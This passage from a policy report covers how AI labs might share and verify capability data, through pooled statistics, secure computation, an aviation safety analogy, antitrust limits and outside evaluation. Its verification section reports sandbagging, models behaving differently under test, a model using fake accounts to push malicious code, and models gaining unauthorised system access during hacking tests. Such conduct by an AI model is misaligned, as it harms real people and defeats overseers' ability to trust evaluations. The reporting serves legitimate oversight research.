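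Suppose companies A, B and C report that AI leads 40%, 55% and 70% of their development work, and the third party publishes the mean, 55%. Company A can multiply 55 by three to get 165, then subtract its own 40 to learn that the other two figures add up to 125. From that alone, B could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. But if A already believes from public hints that B is between 50% and 60%, it can work out that C is between 65% and 75%.

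With only two companies, pooling hides nothing from the participants. If A and B publish their mean of 47.5%, each can calculate the other's figure exactly.

Rivals can also learn more by combining information:

- If A and B tell each other their figures, they can subtract 95 from 165 and find that C reported 70%.
- If the mean rises from 55% to 60% in the next quarter, the total has risen by 15 points. If C is the only company known to have finished a new model, people will attribute most of the rise to C.
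- If a fourth company joins while the other three figures stay the same, and the mean rises to 60%, the new total is 240. The newcomer must have reported 75%.

Rounding the mean helps hide each company's figure. If the third party says only that the mean is between 50% and 60%, A knows only that the other two figures add up to between 110 and 140. Having more participants also helps, because in a group of six, A would learn only the total for the other five.

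A mean can also hide the most important change, a large gain by one company. If C jumped from 70% to 100% and the others did not change, the mean would rise to 65%, just as it would if all three had gained ten points. The highest figure is more useful for early warning, but publishing it would reveal C's exact result, and most people in the industry could probably guess whose it was. The median would be no safer, since it is B's figure.

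Cotra is right that pooling cannot hide three companies' data from one another. How much this matters depends on what the companies fear. If B is mainly worried about bad headlines, journalists who see a mean of 55% have no figure to attribute to B. But an exact mean of three companies reveals too much if B is worried about a rival learning its research priorities.

Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals for AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subverting research, the division of computing power, and the capital share. Incidents seem the best candidate, because companies have a strong reason to hide their own counts, and a rise in the total would be useful to the public even if nobody knew which company was responsible.

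### Calculating a result without revealing the inputs

Pooling data normally requires one party to hold every company's figures, so a single breach could expose them all. Secure computation avoids this by letting companies calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input secret.

To find their total, companies A, B and C first agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 2,040 counts as 40. Each company then splits its figure into three parts, picking the first two at random and choosing the third so that the parts add up to the figure. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two companies.

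| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 40 | 312 | 845 | 883 |
| B's figure, 55 | 670 | 129 | 256 |
| C's figure, 70 | 508 | 931 | 631 |
| Column total, last three digits | 490 | 905 | 770 |

Company A sees only one part of B's figure. That part is 670, which is equally likely whatever B's figure is. Each company adds up the parts it holds and announces the total. The three totals, 490, 905 and 770, add up to 2,165, which counts as 165. Dividing by three gives the mean, 55, and no company has seen another's figure.

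The method hides the inputs, but people can still work things out from the answer. A knows that B's and C's figures add up to 125, for example. Companies therefore have to choose a question whose answer reveals little. They could ask whether any of them has passed 60%, and the answer would be yes. A and B would each learn that at least one rival had passed it, but not which. C would learn nothing, because it already knows it has passed 60%. Answering this question takes a more complicated procedure than adding, but ordinary computers can easily handle it for a few numbers.

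A yes-or-no answer of this kind would suit a common limit on capability. The main weakness is that the calculation can't detect false numbers. If C entered 50 instead of 70, nobody would notice, whereas a third party that saw the figures could at least question an odd one. One solution is for an auditor inside each company to check its figure and sign it electronically, and for the calculation to accept only signed figures.

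### How airlines share safety data

Competing US airlines have pooled sensitive data since 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. According to ASIAS's *History*, the programme began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators, including helicopter and private aviation operators.

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the airlines' data. Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how to collect, store, use and share the data. Business Aviation Insider, a trade magazine, describes MITRE as a trusted third party that reassures operators with privacy concerns.

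The airlines contribute two main kinds of confidential data: digital flight data from aircraft recorders, and reports in which employees voluntarily describe safety problems, including their own mistakes. Airlines remove anything that identifies the crew or the company before submitting the data, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

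A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations must approve every analysis. The FAA pays for the programme, but its use of the confidential data is restricted. In 2013 it had only about 70 accounts with access to that data, and the inspectors who oversee airlines generally had none. In return, airlines have been able since 2010 to compare their own safety performance with a combined figure for the industry.

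The U.S. Code adds further protection by forbidding the FAA to release the voluntary reports, the flight data or the ASIAS studies based on them. Since 2024, the ban has also applied to other federal agencies that receive the material from the FAA. It does not cover data stripped of everything likely to identify the contributor.

#### What the programme has achieved

ASIAS has found hazards that a single airline might have missed. An early study of false or excessive terrain warnings in Northern California went on to identify other places in the country where pilots received many such warnings. ASIAS reports that the study led to three industry-wide safety measures. In 2022, ASIAS analysis also led to a new approach path at Denver's airport, which reduced the risk of collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways.

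The ASIAS programme surely helped make aviation safer, but MITRE's claim that the model has dramatically improved safety is probably too generous. According to ASIAS's own timeline, the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation had already fallen by 83% before the programme began. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that only five of the 76 safety measures that a joint government and industry team had identified since 2007 resulted from confidential ASIAS data.

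#### What secrecy cost

The restrictions also kept useful information from people who could have acted on it. In the auditors' survey, 74% of the FAA inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to provide some of this information by 2010, then postponed this to 2015. HSToday reports that a follow-up audit found that inspectors still had no access to national trends, although by September 2020 ASIAS had data from airlines responsible for 99% of air carrier operations.

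In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. From October 2021 to December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme had access to these data but did not actively monitor them.

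The Army did not take part in ASIAS. The airline took part but could not see the data on how close aircraft had come to each other. The lack of a standard definition of "too close" also made it hard to compare airports or track the risk over time. The board recommended that the FAA create an objective definition and a public database of close encounters.

This supports Cotra's preference for publication. An outside researcher might have noticed the pattern near Washington in a public database, if it was detailed enough. A third party that collects capability data should therefore have a duty to look for warning signs and tell somebody who can act, rather than only answer the questions its board approves.

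#### Where the comparison fails

Removing names works for airlines because there are many of them and each operates many flights, but it would not work for frontier developers. If somebody published the result that a Claude model led 26% of the measured research work and removed only the word "Anthropic", readers would still know which company it was. Even without the model's name, the score, date and amount of computing power could easily identify the company.

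Airlines also have less to lose than AI companies by sharing data. A report about a confusing runway light does not help a competitor sell more tickets, and one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. A capability score, however, describes the product that AI companies are competing to sell. The closest comparison may be a programme in which competing carmakers share crash data through MITRE, initially to study how much automatic emergency braking reduces crashes. This data does concern a product feature, but the cars are already on the road, whereas the most important AI figures concern models that no customer has used.

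Aviation analysts can also learn a lot from combined data because they are looking for hazards that affect many airlines. With a shared limit on AI capability, however, someone would need to know whether each company had kept to it.

The FAA's promise not to use confidential reports for routine oversight would be hard to copy for the same reason. Airlines and their employees report mistakes partly because they expect no punishment, but a company that breaks a capability limit should expect consequences. A third party could keep two separate collections. One would hold voluntary accounts of near-misses, under protections like those in aviation. The other would hold a short list of required figures, such as the capability score, under rules that let the third party report violations.

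## Does competition law allow rivals to exchange this information?

Competition law generally lets rival laboratories warn one another about attacks and contribute to industry-wide statistics. It restricts companies much more when they privately share their plans, and it may prohibit outright any agreement on a slower pace.

### How sharing can reduce competition

Companies compete partly because they don't know what their rivals will do. Suppose Larkmoor, the fictional laboratory, could release its new model in March or keep selling the old one until June. If it doesn't know when its main rival will release, it will probably choose March. If the rival privately mentions that its own model won't be ready before July, Larkmoor can wait until June and still release first. Neither company has agreed to anything or discussed prices, but customers get the better model three months later.

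Larkmoor might spend those three months on safety tests, which is why sharing appeals to people who want companies to slow down. But competition authorities look for this effect, and a good motive does not make the exchange lawful.

### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by improving their products. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive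 way.

Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, although they may also treat an exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and past sales without naming the companies behind individual figures. In *Container Corporation* (1969), it ruled against box makers that held about 90% of their regional market and told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer, even though they had never agreed on what to charge. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that even exchanging prices is not always harmful, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most.

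*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) is closer to the situation in AI because it did not involve product prices. Fourteen oil companies had exchanged detailed salary data through a consultant. A federal appeals court let an employee's lawsuit go ahead, partly because the data were current, specific and hidden from employees.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but don't reach an agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough. Authorities also presume that a company will take a rival's plans into account if it learns them and stays in the market.

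The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges as so likely to do harm that the Commission does not have to prove an actual effect. These include exchanges of information about future production capacity and about the features of future products that matter to consumers. Companies can still defend an exchange if it brings real benefits, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. If the defence fails, the fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

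### Three exchanges compared

American and European competition authorities look at much the same factors, and these lead to very different results for three exchanges that laboratories might consider.

| | Jailbreak alert | Yearly pooled index of research automation | Private exchange of release dates and training plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | Current | Up to a year old | About the future |
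| Detail | Specific to one attack | One figure for the industry | Specific to each company |
| Public or private | Private | Published | Private |
| Effect of having few competitors | Small | Members may work out one another's figures | Makes coordination easier |
| Intermediary | Optional | Collects the figures | None |
| Likely legal risk | Low | Low to moderate | High |

#### The jailbreak alert

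Sharing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards raises less concern under competition law than sharing prices, even when the exchange is recent, specific and private. The prompt does not help a rival predict what the model's developer will charge or release, and customers benefit when every company fixes the weakness. The US Justice Department approved a similar exchange of cybersecurity information among energy companies in 2000.

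The risk rises if the companies also agree how to respond. If they jointly decided to cut off a suspicious customer, for example, that customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testifying that the forum's members had cautiously discussed how to identify adversarial distillation but not how to counter it. It is safer for each company to receive the alert and decide for itself how to respond.

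#### The pooled index

The index is old by the standards of frontier AI and doesn't identify contributors, but it has few of them. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies described "safety zones" for information exchanges they would normally not challenge. The zones were written for health care, but American Action Forum notes that other industries relied on them too. To qualify, a survey had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old, and each statistic needed at least five contributors, none with a weight above 25%. A statistic from six equally weighted laboratories could qualify, since each would have a weight of about 17%, but one from three would fail because each would have 33%.

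The agencies have withdrawn the safety zones, so passing this test no longer guarantees protection, though it is still a sensible guide for designing an exchange. Using an intermediary does not by itself prevent a legal challenge. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors and sells them detailed reports, even though the company removed the processors' names.

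#### The private exchange of plans

Release dates and training plans are the riskiest of the three to share, because they let each company adjust its own schedule to its rivals'. In the EU, the exchange could be unlawful without proof of any effect on competition. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason, but might infer that the companies had agreed on timing. The companies could argue that testers need the dates to prepare, but giving the dates to the testers alone is the kind of less restrictive alternative that defeats a defence at the third step of the rule of reason.

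Larkmoor's quarterly report contains some of this sensitive material, but Larkmoor sends it to the government or a third party, neither of which is a competitor. The legal risk depends on what the third party passes on. A five-point range for Larkmoor's best internal model is less revealing than a release date, but it is still recent, private and specific to one company, and it gives some indication of how good the next product will be. The arrangement would need a lawyer's advice, but the jailbreak alert probably would not need much.

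Publication is usually safer because customers and smaller competitors get the figures too. But under the EU guidelines, even a public announcement can be part of a concerted practice if its main use is to signal a company's intentions to its rivals. A chart of past training losses reveals little about a lab's intentions, but a public offer to slow down if rivals do is closer to such a signal.

### Agreeing to slow down

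An agreement to slow development carries much more legal risk than sharing data, because it restricts what the companies produce. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. A shared limit on capability could fall into this category, since each company would be promising its rivals not to build a better product for a while.

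Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that working together makes their products safer and therefore better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers, but no precedent guarantees this.

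Competition authorities have taken action against carmakers over agreements to limit innovation, not just to raise prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI companies to limit innovation would take a similar form, although it would differ morally because it would hold back a danger rather than a safety improvement.

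The risk depends on how a slowdown works. Felstead compares several designs:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If companies sign separate contracts with a common auditor, which tells them all to pause when one company's model fails a test, they have a better defence than with a direct agreement. But one company's failure still restricts the others.
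- If companies promise one another to pause, they risk per se treatment.
- If a law orders them to stop, they are obeying the law and not conspiring.

Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause credible also help to prove that an agreement exists, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court. Data sharing has the same problem, because a plaintiff would quote any permission to use rivals' figures for pacing. Companies that want only early warning would be much safer if they forbade this use, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement in effect does.

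### How large the risk is

The companies' proposals have already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on behalf of all paying customers. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's call for coordination on the day he published it, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

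The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because a company can endorse a proposal without promising to carry it out. But even a weak case can be expensive. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage, so $100 million in harm would cost the companies $300 million. Felstead also mentions follow-on lawsuits and state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government cannot restrain. A company's lawyer has good reason to advise against cooperating, since the company would pay for a lawsuit but share the benefit of cooperation with everyone else.

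Just Security argues that such fears are now a central reason laboratories don't cooperate more. Its writers helped develop a bill to protect such cooperation, so they are not neutral, but Meserole's testimony supports their argument. Their claim that US companies are not working together against distillation is overstated, because Bloomberg had already reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the same report as evidence that the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. This suggests that the law has limited their cooperation but not prevented it.

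Others think the companies exaggerate the legal obstacle. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they can do more joint safety work than the debate about an exemption implies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

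The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration thinks the companies want an exemption to keep competitors out.

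Both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies take a real legal risk if they agree to slow down together or privately exchange training plans, but a much smaller one if they share jailbreak alerts or well-designed statistics. They also have commercial reasons to keep their progress secret, and it is easier to cite legal advice than to admit that they don't want their rivals to know.

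### Ways to reduce the risk

#### Asking the government first

A company can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. That is too slow for an urgent warning, but laboratories could get one letter covering a whole reporting scheme before it starts. The antitrust agencies can also work faster. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

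Letters do not bind private plaintiffs or states, but they would make federal enforcers' views clear. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a senior US official as saying that enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. A detailed request about a reporting scheme would give enforcers a specific proposal to assess.

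General guidance would help companies that have no specific plan yet. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson dissented from that decision. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center asked for clearer rules on safety testing and standards. The update was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

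In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Companies can already get limited protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act guarantees courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and that it can limit damages to actual harm. The Act could cover joint work on a common capability test, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

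#### An exemption by law

The usual model for an exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threats, but companies remained nervous. Congress then specified in the Act that exchanging threat information or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law.

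The act's future is uncertain. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The Congressional Research Service describes one extension that ran to 30 January 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current extension lasts until 11 December 2026 and that industry groups want a renewal through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

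Even if Congress renews the act, it would do little to protect exchanges of progress data. A jailbreak might count as a method of defeating a security control, but a capability score is not a cyber threat. The act also does not permit exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning", which would probably include training schedules.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill that would go further. It covers six kinds of AI security risk, including a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI whose self-improvement creates one of the other risks. Companies could share information about these risks, and could coordinate delays if they notified the Justice Department first. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. Gold (2026), in *Senators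 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Evidence that AI had begun to automate research dangerously could qualify under the Schiff-Banks bill. A routine quarterly score might not, because companies would struggle to prove that they shared it exclusively to address a covered risk. A law meant to support regular reporting would need to specify which figures companies may share and with whom.

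#### Meeting under government supervision

Amodei has suggested that the government could mediate the companies' discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An official's presence may discourage the companies from discussing prices or release dates, but it does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1940, when oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support prices.

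Companies may jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would restrict competition, because the Sherman Act does not prohibit lobbying. AI laboratories could therefore jointly propose a reporting law under which each would send its figures to an agency without exchanging anything with a rival.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can bring companies together more formally to make a voluntary agreement for national defence. Companies that follow the agreement's terms get a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for AI, the government would have to find that AI posed a direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general and the FTC would help review and monitor the agreement. This would require a considerable change of position from the administration, which calls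 the companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors.

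## How can outsiders check that the reported figures are true?

Outsiders can check much of what a laboratory reports if it gives them access, as METR showed in the autumn of 2026 when it measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They can check much less from a published report alone, because a laboratory can mislead readers with figures that are all correct.

### How correct figures can mislead

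A company can choose tests that suit its models. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch's index were in line with the existing trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks and Epoch's depends more on hard mathematics. Todd thinks Anthropic's mix is the better guide to whether AI will speed up AI research, so the choice may be sound, but a company with two such indexes could publish whichever it preferred.

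Estimates of a speed-up also depend on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Anthropic estimates that progress up to Mythos Preview had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress on a chart that keeps the best score flat between releases. Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing a sloping line from each record-setting model to the next.

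Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which would benefit a company close to an agreed limit. The model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

Leaving out the strongest internal models can hide part of an acceleration, as Mowshowitz found with Anthropic's scores. A cut-off date can have the same effect even if the lab conceals nothing. Anthropic's August report covered only the models the company had on 15 July.

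Definitions can change as well. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Progress of 28 points a year would meet the speed condition if the baseline were 14, but not if it were 16. Anthropic updated its threshold for AI research automation between its previous risk report and the August one. The new version may be better, but it makes the two reports harder to compare.

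The hardest problem is that models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. Outsiders who see only a summary table have much less evidence than either team, so they could not settle the question either.

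### METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed

METR avoided several of these problems by working from internal records. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal records, including headcount and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

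The assessment covered how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress and whether any bottleneck would stop it from speeding up further.

#### How much faster

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News shortened the comparison period to "a year ago".

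The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be misleading. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complicated work.

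#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, a simple calculation puts progress without AI's help at 1.2 times the earlier rate.

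The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. But outsiders can still check whether the published figures are consistent with each other. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the project or see the unredacted version, tried this.

Cotra's calculation starts from two sources of progress, more training compute and better methods. Suppose each contributed one unit a year to the old pace. If the total doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

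Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour from researchers. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold boost.

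The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the same calculation would give about three to five times before adjusting for harder ideas.

#### Whether it could go faster still

On the second question, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR's finding is harder to trust than the measurement of past speed, because it is a forecast and readers cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

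The result seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR is therefore unlikely to have just confirmed what it already believed. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Although it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, other experts cannot use the table to try a different interpretation.

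#### Just under two

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic described a significant boost from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

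The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But two was also the level in Anthropic's threshold, so the wording placed the company below a threshold that it might already have crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it had already done so.

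### METR's review of the misalignment risk

In October, METR had published a lighter review of another part of the same risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers used only the internal version of the report.

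Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve, and this happens sooner if they are improving twice as fast.

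Examples that Anthropic included in its internal report but left out of the public one led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about Anthropic's published monitoring figures, such as the tiny share of agent actions that it blocks.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed only some wording and minor points, none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the four companies it covered withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. But in that report Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence about how fast it is progressing. This small sample suggests that companies will let an evaluator publish harsh judgements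 about their safety work but will withhold evidence about their progress.

### Five levels of checking

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company will say in public | Whether the figures are right or complete |
| Document review | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the underlying data are true |
| Repeated tests by an outsider | That a model can do at least this well | That it can do no better, or that the company has no stronger model |
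| Continuous access | Whether the report matches internal records and practice | What the company keeps out of those records |
| Checks on physical inputs | Roughly how much computing power a site uses | How capable the resulting models are |

A company's statement in a securities filing deserves more trust than the same statement in a blog post, because investors can sue over the filing if it is false.

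#### Document review

Reviewers can catch mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It agreed with the report that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

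Reviewers mostly see what the company gives them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Even so, METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

#### Repeated tests

An outsider who reruns the tests does not have to trust the company's scores, but outside testing before release still relies heavily on the company. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

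Outsiders could make cheating risky by repeating only some of the tests. Suppose a company had falsified ten of 212 scores. An outsider who repeated 20 tests at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one false score, and one who repeated 40 would have about an 88% chance. This works only if the outsider chooses the tests and the company provides the same model and settings that produced the reported scores. It would not reveal a stronger model that the company had left off the list.

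#### Continuous access

An evaluator who works inside the company can look for that missing model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators with this access can check whether a definition changes from one quarter to the next, and ask the people who ran a test how hard they tried.

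Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal things the company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

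Greater access also makes the evaluator a more attractive target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

Auditors also cannot check a vague claim, however much access they have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Capability figures, such as a score of 181 on a fixed test, are easier to verify than a claim that a model is "safe enough", provided the companies agree on a reporting format.

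#### Physical inputs

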